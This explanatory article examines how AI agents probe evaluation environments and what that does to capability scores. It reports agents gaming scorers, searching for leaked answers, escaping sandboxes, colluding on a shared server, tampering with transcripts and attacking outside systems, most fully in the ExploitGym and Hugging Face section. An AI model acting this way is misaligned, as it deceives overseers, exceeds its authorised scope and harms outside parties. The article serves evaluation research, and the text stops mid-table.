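# AI agents that probe their test environment instead of solving the task, and what this does to capability measurements

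## What is environment probing, and when does it replace the task?

Environment probing is when an AI agent examines or tests systems that surround its task but aren't part of it, such as the computer it runs on, the network or the program that marks its answer. An agent is a language model that works in many steps, running commands and using tools. Developers and outside evaluators give agents test tasks to estimate what the models can do, and the scores inform decisions about release and deployment. A score is hard to interpret when the agent put much of its effort into the test system. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) reported that during one security test its models had spent "a substantial amount of inference compute", the computation a model uses while it works, on getting internet access. Smaller cases go back to at least 2024.

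### One attempt, from instruction to score

Much of the evidence comes from capture-the-flag tasks, which are security exercises solved by finding a hidden string called the flag. Each task in *Cybench* (2024), a public set, has a description, starter files and an evaluator that checks the answer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a private set. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes the setup in enough detail to follow one attempt from start to finish.

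The attempt begins with two messages to the model. The first is a 144-word system message containing instructions to work without a user's help and be tenacious, a list of the model's tools, and an explanation that it operates a Linux machine through an intermediary program. The second sets the task. In a sample that AISI wrote for publication, a remote machine called "victim" runs a service. The agent cannot log in to the machine, but it may communicate with the service over the network and has a copy of its source code. In another sample, the task message contains only the flag format and the line "Check your first step before you leap."

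A language model only produces text, and software called a scaffold, or harness, turns that text into action. At each step the model writes a message, which may contain reasoning, commentary and a request to use a tool. The scaffold runs the tool and returns the output, and the model writes its next message. If the model doesn't request a tool, the scaffold inserts a line telling it to continue. AISI's agents had five tools: a command line, Python, two programs for taking compiled software apart, and a tool for submitting a flag. The commands ran in a sandbox, a closed computer environment that the agent is supposed to stay inside throughout the test.

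The attempt ended when the agent submitted the correct flag, the conversation outgrew the amount of text the model can take in at once, or the model used up its token budget of 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. AISI allowed any number of submissions, so a wrong flag had no penalty beyond the tokens it used.

The scorer, the program that decides whether an attempt succeeded, can be very simple for a task of this kind. In the capture-the-flag example in AISI's *Tutorial* for Inspect, the institute's evaluation software, an attempt passes if the submitted answer contains the correct flag. The scorer doesn't check how the agent got the flag. To find that out, an evaluator has to read the transcript, the record of instructions, commentary, tool calls and outputs. AISI collected 6,390 transcripts in this study, from nine models that each made ten attempts at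 71 tasks, and most were 100 to 800 messages long. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from programming, where an agent that fixes a bug may have understood it or may have copied the fix from the project's own history, and both count as a pass.

### Four kinds of behaviour that look alike

Transcripts of both good and bad attempts are full of network scans and file listings. To solve the "victim" task, an agent must explore by reading the source code, connecting to the service, sending it unusual inputs and studying the replies. Some exploration beyond what the task requires is also ordinary. AISI's *Incident Report* on a July 2026 cyber test says that agents often explore a test environment to find out what they can access, and it distinguishes this from trying to break out.

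Test environments are also often incomplete or broken, and an agent may have to repair something before it can begin, such as by installing a missing software package. When it ran SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gave agents internet access so that they could install the packages a task depended on. Some agents used the same access to look up how the software's maintainers had later fixed the bug.

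Out-of-scope probing starts when the agent turns to something that neither the task nor a repair requires. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a clear case from a programming task. Agents assumed the answers to a set of contest problems were stored within their reach and wrote code to read them, but there were no answers there.

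When such a search finds the answer, the agent can submit it instead of solving the task. CAISI found transcripts in which OpenAI's GPT-5, working on a Cybench challenge from a past competition, found a write-up of the solution on the web, extracted the flag and submitted it. The flag was correct, so the attempt passed even though GPT-5 had not solved the security problem.

A single attempt can shift from one of these to another. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, includes an example from November 2026 in which an agent was recovering data from a database. The agent deleted its own input, then wrote in its reasoning that recovery inside the sandbox was "definitively impossible". It noted that if the task came from a public benchmark, the set-up script with the exact data might be online, and it found the solution there. The agent had started by trying to repair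 damage and ended up taking a shortcut, and no single step looks like the point where it decided to do so.

In a similar early case, from 2024, OpenAI was testing its o1-preview model on a capture-the-flag challenge that had failed to start. As *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) recounts, the model searched the network, found a management service that belonged to the surrounding test system, and used it to start the challenge. It then obtained the flag through that system, without solving the challenge as OpenAI had set it. The test ran on an isolated network, so the model could not readily reach anything outside. The 2025 paper calls the episode "a clear instance of reward hacking", which may overstate the case. A human contestant whose challenge was down would also look for the fault, and restarting a dead server is a repair. But the model did more than repair the challenge,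 because it got the flag through a management service that was not part of it.

### Why security tests blur the line

In a security test, the agent is supposed to attack a computer, which in most other tests would plainly mean it had left its task. AISI says its tasks require agents to hack "but only within limits", and each task has a scope and a set of rules. A network scan is therefore required exploration when aimed at the target machine, "victim", but out-of-scope probing when aimed at the machine that hosts the sandbox. To tell the two apart, a reader of the transcript has to know which machine each address belongs to.

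The agent's instructions may not settle the matter either. The sample prompt consists of a riddle and a flag format, with nothing about scope. After the July 2026 incident, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, AISI acknowledged that it had not specifically told them to avoid such uses of the internet. It had not been clear before then that models with alignment training needed to be told. METR also raises the possibility that a model may treat a test as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge, especially where hacking is already expected.

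An agent can also attack the right machine without solving the task. In CVE-Bench, another security benchmark, an agent must exploit a particular known vulnerability, and it is scored on whether it causes a stated effect on a target server. In one task, the server had to stop responding. CAISI found that GPT-4o achieved this by overwhelming the server with data instead of exploiting the vulnerability. The attack produced the effect the scorer was checking for but gave no evidence of the model's skill with the vulnerability.

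### What counts as cheating

Evaluators define cheating differently. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines it as an attempt to reach a goal through a shortcut, workaround or unintended solution that is "out of scope for the task or explicitly disallowed by the rules". An attempt counts even if it fails, and AISI does not take the label to imply an intent to deceive. METR, in its 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, used the word for behaviour that "improves evaluation performance" by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task disallows.

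Suppose an agent searches the scorer's files for the flag, finds nothing and runs out of tokens. AISI would count this as cheating. Under a strict reading of METR's definition it is not cheating, because the agent's performance did not improve. In practice, the two organisations differ less than this suggests, because METR also writes of cheating "attempts", which it normally marks as failures. In 2025 it also counted searching for non-existent contest answers as reward hacking, though it conceded that it was not clear this was really cheating.

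An agent's behavior can also fit METR's definition without fitting AISI's. CAISI found that a configuration file that agents could read accidentally contained a Cybench flag. Using the flag would exploit a fault in the environment, so METR's definition covers it. AISI's definition covers it only if the file was out of scope or a rule forbade the agent to use it, and a task's designer may never have considered whether to allow this.

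CAISI's definition avoids this difficulty by starting from the purpose of the test. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, say that a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluator has implemented it, and solves the task in a way that undermines the measurement. NIST's *Background* to that work adds that whether a model cheated depends on the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. This definition works well for the overwhelmed server but less well for probing, since it concerns tasks that the model solved. AISI's definition fits probing better because it also includes unsuccessful searches, and CAISI itself found that attempts were much more common than successes. Cheating rates from these organisations are therefore not directly comparable.

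### Reward hacking, and the cost of a failed search

Many writers call all of this reward hacking. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model receives a numerical reward for success and gradually does more of whatever earned it. If a training task has a loophole, a model can earn the reward without doing the task, and training then reinforces exploiting the loophole. METR points out that a model under evaluation receives no reward. Its behaviour is evidence of what it learned in training environments that presumably resembled the test.

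Probing is often the search that comes before a reward hack, but each can occur without the other. When CAISI asked OpenAI's o4-mini to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, the model disabled the check, which took no exploration of the surrounding system. An agent may also probe the sandbox at length, find nothing and then solve the task honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) allows for such mixtures by scoring correctness and exploitation separately, so a run can be both correct and exploitative.

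Probing uses up an agent's budget even when it finds nothing. Every command and output uses tokens, and because the scaffold feeds earlier messages back to the model at each step, failed attempts also take up space in its context window. AISI saw a milder version of this. Several of its nine models used part of their budget on reminders to continue or on notices that a flag was wrong, and AISI thought this clutter might have worsened their performance. Probing can use far more. If an agent with 2.5 million tokens uses two million to probe the sandbox, it has a fifth of its budget left for the challenge. If it then fails, the scorer records the same result as for an agent that worked on the challenge throughout and failed.

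Probing can replace the task gradually, by using up the token budget. A few probing commands make no difference to the result, but enough of them leave too few tokens for a solution that the model could otherwise have found. That threshold depends on how many tokens the task needs. A successful shortcut replaces the task outright, however few tokens it took.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

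Evaluators assume that a model taking a capability test is trying to do the task. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates what a system can do (its capabilities) from what it tends to do (its propensities). *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws a related distinction between having a capability (competence) and successfully displaying it (performance). A score measures performance, and evaluators infer competence from it.

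The inference can fail, as the results for one of AISI's nine models show. In at least 30% of its attempts, the model, labelled B4, did not engage with the task and kept producing refusals, usually by entering them in the tool for submitting flags. It called that tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 was able to solve the tasks it had not tried. Refusing and probing are different behaviours, but both leave an evaluator unable to tell whether the model could have solved the task.

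The usual statistical model of test results has no place for this. In item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, the probability of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the ability of the test-taker, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness with which the chance of success rises, and σ the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a different curve for propensities, of which a model can have too much as well as too little:

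P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Here θ is the strength of a tendency, b₁ and b₂ are the lower and upper edges of the range that suits the task, and A scales the peak of the curve to 1. In tests on four tendencies, including risk aversion, capabilities and tendencies together predicted results better than either did alone.

Exploration was not one of the four, but it seems to fit the curve. An agent that looks only at the files it receives will miss the weakness in the service on "victim", while one that keeps looking everywhere will run out of tokens before exploiting it. More capable agents may still explore too much. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of whether models under pressure use dangerous tools, found that this tendency was largely independent of general capability.

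## What did the ExploitGym agents spend their effort on?

The test behind OpenAI's July 2026 statement was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. During the test, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By then, many of the agents involved had given up on their tasks and were trying to find out how the scorer worked.

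### How ExploitGym records a success

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. For each task, the agent receives the program's source code, a description of one vulnerability and an input that triggers it. The agent must build on this input until it can run its own code on the target with privileges it should not have. It proves this by submitting a flag that it can obtain only with those privileges.

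Wang and colleagues count a captured flag as a success only if a second AI agent, acting as a judge, reads the transcript and finds that the attack used the vulnerability named in the task. With two hours per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but had only 120 successes, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 and had 157. When a flag did not count, the agent had usually come across a more useful flaw close to the intended one. In rarer cases, it had decided that the intended flaw was unusable and looked for another way in.

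Wang and colleagues tested the judges on 58 transcripts that two of the researchers labelled by hand. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the labels on all 58, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. The paper does not describe a test of the judges against agents that were trying to deceive them, as OpenAI's agents later tried to do.

Some of the tasks are probably impossible, because a bug that crashes a program does not always let an attacker take it over. Wang and colleagues do not have a working attack for every task. They estimate that 60–70% of the tasks are solvable with the usual defences switched off, according to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a blog post whose author asked them.

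### From a request for help to a break-in

OpenAI wanted to estimate the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the classifiers that block risky security work in its products and used models less inclined to refuse such work. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection. Agents could install software packages only through a shared server inside OpenAI's network.

In its technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble to May 2026, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another on this package server. By 4 July, agents had overloaded the server until it failed. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes, and resumed its security tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for the response did not yet know that agents had been leaving notes there.

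OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, but on 8 July the agents found one another again. One agent had concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed other agents using the same package server, so it left a request for help there. Others answered, and within three hours 53 agents had posted.

Around the same time, agents reached the open internet through the package server. On 10 July, one agent found publicly exposed login credentials for Hugging Face and shared them. On 11 July, agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on its servers, and by the next day they had administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own network on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face a day later, and made its involvement public on 21 July.

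In that first public statement, OpenAI said its models had spent a "substantial amount" of compute on getting internet access, but it gave no figure. The phrase covers only the effort to get online, not the days of work that followed.

### What the agents on the message board worked on

The best evidence on those days comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint project with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and by the end of 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of these ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

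In the board's first hours, agents used it mostly to share ideas for legitimate attacks on their targets, although they were not supposed to cooperate. They also soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without attacking the target, and one agent confirmed the method against a real flag. Many scorers would have accepted these flags, but the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a judge to review their transcripts and reject any flag produced this way.

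By 10 July, most messages were about getting past this judge. METR sorts the agents' ideas into three groups: replacing the target with an easier one, altering the record of what an agent had done, and interfering with the scoring itself. METR reports the last two groups together because the model that classified the messages could not reliably separate them. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects and accounted for about 60% of the messages and files on the board on the afternoon of 11 July. As far as METR could tell, the agents had found no general way past the expected judge by 13 July.

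Many agents recognised that this was not what OpenAI had asked for. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." OpenAI has not published its prompt (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), but METR reports that the instructions clearly limited agents to the named vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. Under the benchmark's standard prompt, which *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* quotes in part, the attack also "must rely on the given vulnerability". The rules explicitly disallowed the agents' conduct, so it meets AISI's definition of cheating.

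Some agents spent effort on work that could not benefit them. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Among other projects, it promoted experiments to observe the scorer. The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped, so an agent that set up such an experiment would never see the result, but the others would. Coordinators looked for volunteers with few tokens left, and some of the volunteers crashed or ended their own runs. One agent with a very large remaining budget also agreed to stop early, reasoning that its chances were already poor: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

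### Solutions or the scorer?

OpenAI and the investigators give different accounts of what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and said that they had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Its August technical report likewise said that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". But METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer "rather than stealing answer keys".

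METR's main evidence is a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, during the hour when the most agents joined. An AI agent read their transcripts and noted every reason for joining it could find, usually several per agent.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or transcripts from a private dataset | 89 |
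| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| A way to reset the target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI agent had to choose one main reason for each of the 100, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or other agents' transcripts for about 30. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they cover a single hour, well after the agents had learned to generate flags. Even so, they are better evidence than OpenAI offers for its own account, which includes no count of motives.

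The disagreement is smaller than the summaries suggest. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day as METR's findings, OpenAI again names the search for solutions as a primary driver. But it adds that thinking about the scorer often kept agents working on Hugging Face "even though they had already found the correct flag days before", so those agents were no longer looking for a flag.

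An agent that had generated a flag might still have been looking for a solution. In ExploitGym, the solution is an attack that uses the right vulnerability, and the flag is only proof that the attack worked. The agent could still want another agent's working attack, so that it had something legitimate to show the judge. Other agents' transcripts might contain such an attack and show how the scorer had treated it. METR found it was often hard to tell whether agents were looking for a solution or trying to learn about the scorer. OpenAI reports that agents downloaded private files from CyberGym, a related benchmark, but these could have served either purpose.

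The balance also seems to have shifted over time. Interest in Hugging Face's private data began on 9 July, when the agent that had started the message board noticed a restricted dataset of CyberGym transcripts and thought it might be useful. OpenAI's description fits that stage fairly well. By 11 July, many agents were confident that their tasks were impossible and had little reason to search for a solution, so METR's description is a better fit for the attack at its height.

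The investigators made a stronger claim to Fortune, saying that "nearly all" of the agents' effort went into convincing the scorer that they had obtained their flags legitimately. The investigators' published figures support "most" more clearly than "nearly all". Agents on the board spent the first hours mainly on the tasks, and about 30 of the 100 agents in the sample joined the attack mainly for solutions or transcripts.

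### The check that OpenAI did not run

There was no judge. OpenAI, the primary source for this, states that its own version of the scorer "didn’t check whether the proper solution was used", so a correct flag was enough to pass. OpenAI adds that the agents did all of this for "no improvement on evaluation score". METR reports the same understanding of the scorer and notes that agents could have achieved a perfect score by submitting the flags they had generated on the first night.

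An agent that submitted a generated flag would have passed a task it had not solved, so cheating could have raised the scores. The attack on Hugging Face and the work on deceiving a judge could not have raised them further, because a generated flag was already enough to pass.

How often this happened is not public. OpenAI published no scores with its statement, and METR did not look closely at the agents' final submissions. Many of the agents may never have submitted anything. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks some outside process probably ended their runs.

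The missing check matters even for agents that never tried to generate a flag. Without it, OpenAI was counting captured flags, and Wang and colleagues regard capturing a flag as necessary but not sufficient for success. In their own runs, counting this way would have raised GPT-5.5's result from 120 tasks to 210.

### The unpublished share of compute

Neither OpenAI nor METR has published what share of total compute went into probing. METR's percentages measure what the agents discussed on the message board, which is only a rough guide to how they spent their budgets, because a short message may report work that took many tokens.

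The figures also leave out most of the agents. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 1,200 agents on the board were at most 6% of the total. They probably used a larger share of the compute than that, since OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when they worked with more reasoning effort. Little is known about what the other agents did. METR reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, and OpenAI had selected nearly all of them because they contained signs of the message board or the intrusion.

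The package server's entries suggest that probing went well beyond the messages. The part of the server that housed the board held about 20 million entries, and only 1.2 million of them were messages or pieces of shared files. METR estimates from a random sample that more than 90% of the remaining entries came from agents cheating on security tasks, many of them trying to reach web addresses related to the tests. Fewer than 5% looked like ordinary package installation. A short script can create thousands of entries using very few tokens, so the number of entries doesn't show how much compute the agents used either.

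The record is fairly complete for the agents that did use the board. The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which turned out to contain roughly 30% of the relevant activity. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied a much larger set for the third visit. They then picked 100 messages at random and could trace 93 to the exact step at which an agent had written them.

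The analysis is less certain. The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR found no case of them lying about the material, but was not confident that it would have noticed. Some transcripts were also unreliable in places because agents had tampered with them.

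OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report before publication. METR states that, except where the text notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. But those conclusions concern what the agents did and why, not how much compute they used. OpenAI withheld, among other details, figures on transcript length and the size of the agents' budgets, which an outside reader would need to estimate how much compute the probing used.

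## How often do models do this in evaluations?

ExploitGym was an extreme case, and no one has published a rate from it. Several evaluators have counted cheating in transcripts from other tests. In the most systematic count, AISI detected attempts to cheat in roughly one run in ten. Other published figures range from six runs in more than 140,000 to 39% of scenarios, probably in large part because evaluators counted different things and the agents had access to different things.

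### Five models on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks

In July 2026 AISI published a study of attempted cheating by three OpenAI models and two Anthropic models on its cyber tasks. It had not prompted any of them to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for each model:

| Model | Runs with a detected attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
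| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's rate is 67 of 475 runs. The Decoder does not give run counts for the other models, but their rates all match whole numbers of runs out of 475 (60, 54, 43 and 37), so AISI probably ran each model 475 times.

With samples of that size, chance alone could move a rate by two or three percentage points either way. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview is larger than chance would easily explain, but the order of the three OpenAI models could well change if AISI repeated the study. If AISI ran each task several times, as it has in other work, the uncertainty is even greater, because attempts at the same task tend to have similar results.

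AISI found the attempts with an LLM monitor, a language model that read transcripts of the agent's reasoning and actions and flagged specified behaviour. The monitor labelled both the whole run and individual actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It also tested the monitor on examples of cheating that people had already identified, to estimate how many cases it missed.

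AISI describes the rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. The test on known examples can't fully measure how many it misses, because it includes only cheating that people found, and the monitor may do worse on cheating that people also find hard to spot. The agents' reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so the monitor had less evidence for those two models.

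The rates are probably too low, but they are strict lower bounds only if every flagged run is a real case. AISI reduced the monitor's false alarms but does not claim to have eliminated them, so a few of the 67 flagged GPT-5.4 runs may not be real cases.

The rates also count how often models try to cheat, but most readers of a capability score will care more about how often the cheating succeeds. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated any result it has reported.

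### What the agents tried

The common methods in AISI's study were searching the internet for solutions, probing the evaluation software to see whether it would leak the answer, and attacking systems other than the target, sometimes including the machine the agent was running on. Agents often used several methods over the course of the evaluation, and sometimes more than one in a single run. In one run, on a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, the agent tried to get into AISI's infrastructure from an outside service.

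The types of violation differed between developers. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, with GPT-5.6 Sol searching the most, while Anthropic's models tended to bypass sandbox restrictions. Claude Mythos Preview also had a high rate of violations that did not fit AISI's named categories.

These rates differ from the rate of environment probing because they include web searches for a solution, which need not involve examining the test system, and exclude any probing that stayed within the rules.

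### Do more capable models cheat more?

AISI found no clear trend between a model's capability and how often it cheats. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five, although it had solved more ExploitGym tasks than GPT-5.5. AISI concludes that the details of a model's training, including its alignment training, strongly affect how often it cheats. CyberScoop's *AI models keep getting caught cheating* goes further, reporting that cheating "was not related to" capability, but five models from two developers are too few to establish that.

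However, NIST cites work by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, who made impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that more capable models generally cheated more. The two results may be compatible. Cheating is the only way to pass an impossible task, and more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat. But they are also more likely to complete a solvable task honestly, so they have less need to cheat on it.

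### Successes and attempts in CAISI's tests

An earlier study shows how much the measured cheating rate depends on whether an evaluator counts attempts or successes. In December 2025, CAISI published a search of transcripts it had collected for other purposes. A language model flagged possible cheating, and people checked every reported success.

Models rarely passed tasks this way. On Cybench's 40 tasks, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge with the help of an online solution, one such case for OpenAI's o3, and none for nine other models. CAISI also ran each model once on each of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks. o3 passed two (0.4%) after reading a later version of the software, and o4-mini passed five (1%) with changes that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug.

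More models cheated successfully on CVE-Bench, where five produced the required effect on the server without using the intended vulnerability. CAISI's set had only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in a few of them. The cheating rate on such a small set depends as much on how many of its tasks have loopholes as on the models.

Unsuccessful attempts were far more common. CAISI looked for flag guessing on Cybench in 14 models, and every model guessed on at least one task. Some guessed in most of their attempts, but no guess was correct. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents edited the tests used to grade their work, but this had no effect because the scorer restored the original tests before grading.

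So the same study could support a cheating rate under 1% or, for some models, over 50%, depending on whether flag guesses count as cheating. Guessing is also a poor measure of environment probing, because an agent can guess a flag from the wording of the task, using few tokens and without examining any system.

CAISI's results also suggest that more capable models can be more successful at finding solutions online, even if they don't try more often. Only o3 and GPT-5 found Cybench solutions this way. Both were among the newer and more capable models in the study, and GPT-5 succeeded more often than o3. If this pattern holds, the number of false passes could grow as models improve, even if the rate of attempts stays the same.

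### Nineteen actions on the open internet

In late July 2026, agents in another AISI test took actions that affected people outside it. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built to resemble real ones, and ran seven models on them 122 times in all. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but the agents had open internet access to download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability.

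On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI then reviewed the full set of runs with automated scans and expert reading, and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
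| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent harmful files and messages to real people and planted instructions where other AI systems might follow them. AISI found no evidence that any of this caused real-world harm.

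Mythos 5 took such actions in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, but these percentages are uncertain. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. That agent also left accounts, files and instructions online, which later agents found and used, so the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent. The other five models averaged fewer than nine runs each, so a model that misbehaved in one run out of ten could easily have taken no such actions in the runs it had.

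AISI counts all 19 actions as outside the task's intended scope. But the agents were allowed to go online, and nothing specifically told them not to use the internet against outsiders or deceive people. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to wrongly believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the scope. AISI does not think this mistake fully explains the behaviour, because in some other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still acted this way.

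In the 122 runs, no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems, so an evaluator who counted only sandbox escapes would have recorded none.

### Searching for the answers outside security tests

Agents also look for ready-made answers in tests unrelated to hacking. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The models were from 2025 or earlier and included GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1. In some runs, the agent searched Hugging Face for the benchmark instead of solving the task.

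Kapoor and colleagues searched for shortcuts in 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks, not in all 21,730 runs. They used Docent, a tool in which language models search transcripts for behaviour that a researcher specifies. They found eight cases, 0.5% of the transcripts searched, in which an agent had located the official answer, either in the benchmark's dataset on Hugging Face or in a research paper online. All eight came from one benchmark, AssistantBench, so the rate there was higher.

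AssistantBench tasks require multi-step web research, such as gathering facts from different sites, so an evaluator can't cut off internet access without making them impossible. An agent that looks up the benchmark is using a permitted tool, and its search differs from ordinary work only in purpose.

On the other two benchmarks, agents took a different kind of shortcut, which requires no probing. In CORE-Bench, agents have to reproduce the results of research papers, and in SciCode they have to program scientific algorithms. In several cases, agents wrote plausible-looking answers directly into their code to pass the tests.

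Kapoor and colleagues also found that in roughly 40% of failed tasks, agents ran into at least one obstacle in the environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. A simple count of commands aimed at the environment would therefore include attempts to fix such obstacles as well as probing.

The researchers checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand. This shows how often the tool's flags are wrong but not how many cases it missed, so there may have been more than the eight it found.

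### Anthropic's weakened sandbox

The newest figures are from Anthropic's November 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and recorded whether a model used login credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also describes a lower tendency to escape in controlled tests.

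These three rates are easier to compare than most because they come from the same developer and the same kind of test. The high rate for Mythos 5 fits AISI's results, since it took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions on the cyber ranges. Mythos 5.2 is later and more capable but has a far lower rate, which supports AISI's view that capability alone does not determine this behaviour.

Anthropic had weakened the sandbox on purpose, so the 3.1% measures how often Mythos 5.2 goes through an opening, not how often it would probe ordinary tests. In a sound sandbox, the same model might search for a long time without finding an opening, and a count of outside files used would miss that search.

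The model may also have behaved differently because it suspected a test. In a separate audit by Anthropic, awareness of being tested influenced a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how that awareness changes the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, which would make 3.1% too low. It might also take more liberties because it assumes nothing in the sandbox is real.

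### Rare break-ins in a very large set of runs

Anthropic also has a figure at the low end of the range, from a review of its past cyber evaluations that it carried out after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The three incidents took place in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, or about one run in 23,500, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026). By early September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

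The rate is low partly because a run counted only if a person had misconfigured the environment's network and the agent then reached the internet and broke into a real system. Many of the 141,006 runs probably offered no route to the internet. An agent that searched for a route and failed would not appear among the six.

Anthropic uses yet another denominator for Mythos 5.1, reporting unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single response, and a long run can contain hundreds of them. If every run had 200 completions, a rate of 0.01% per completion could mean an unwanted action in as many as 2% of runs. Anthropic also reports that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, an incident it rated low in severity.

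### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The studies differ in almost every respect that affects a rate.

| Study | Behaviour counted | Denominator | Access | Detection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
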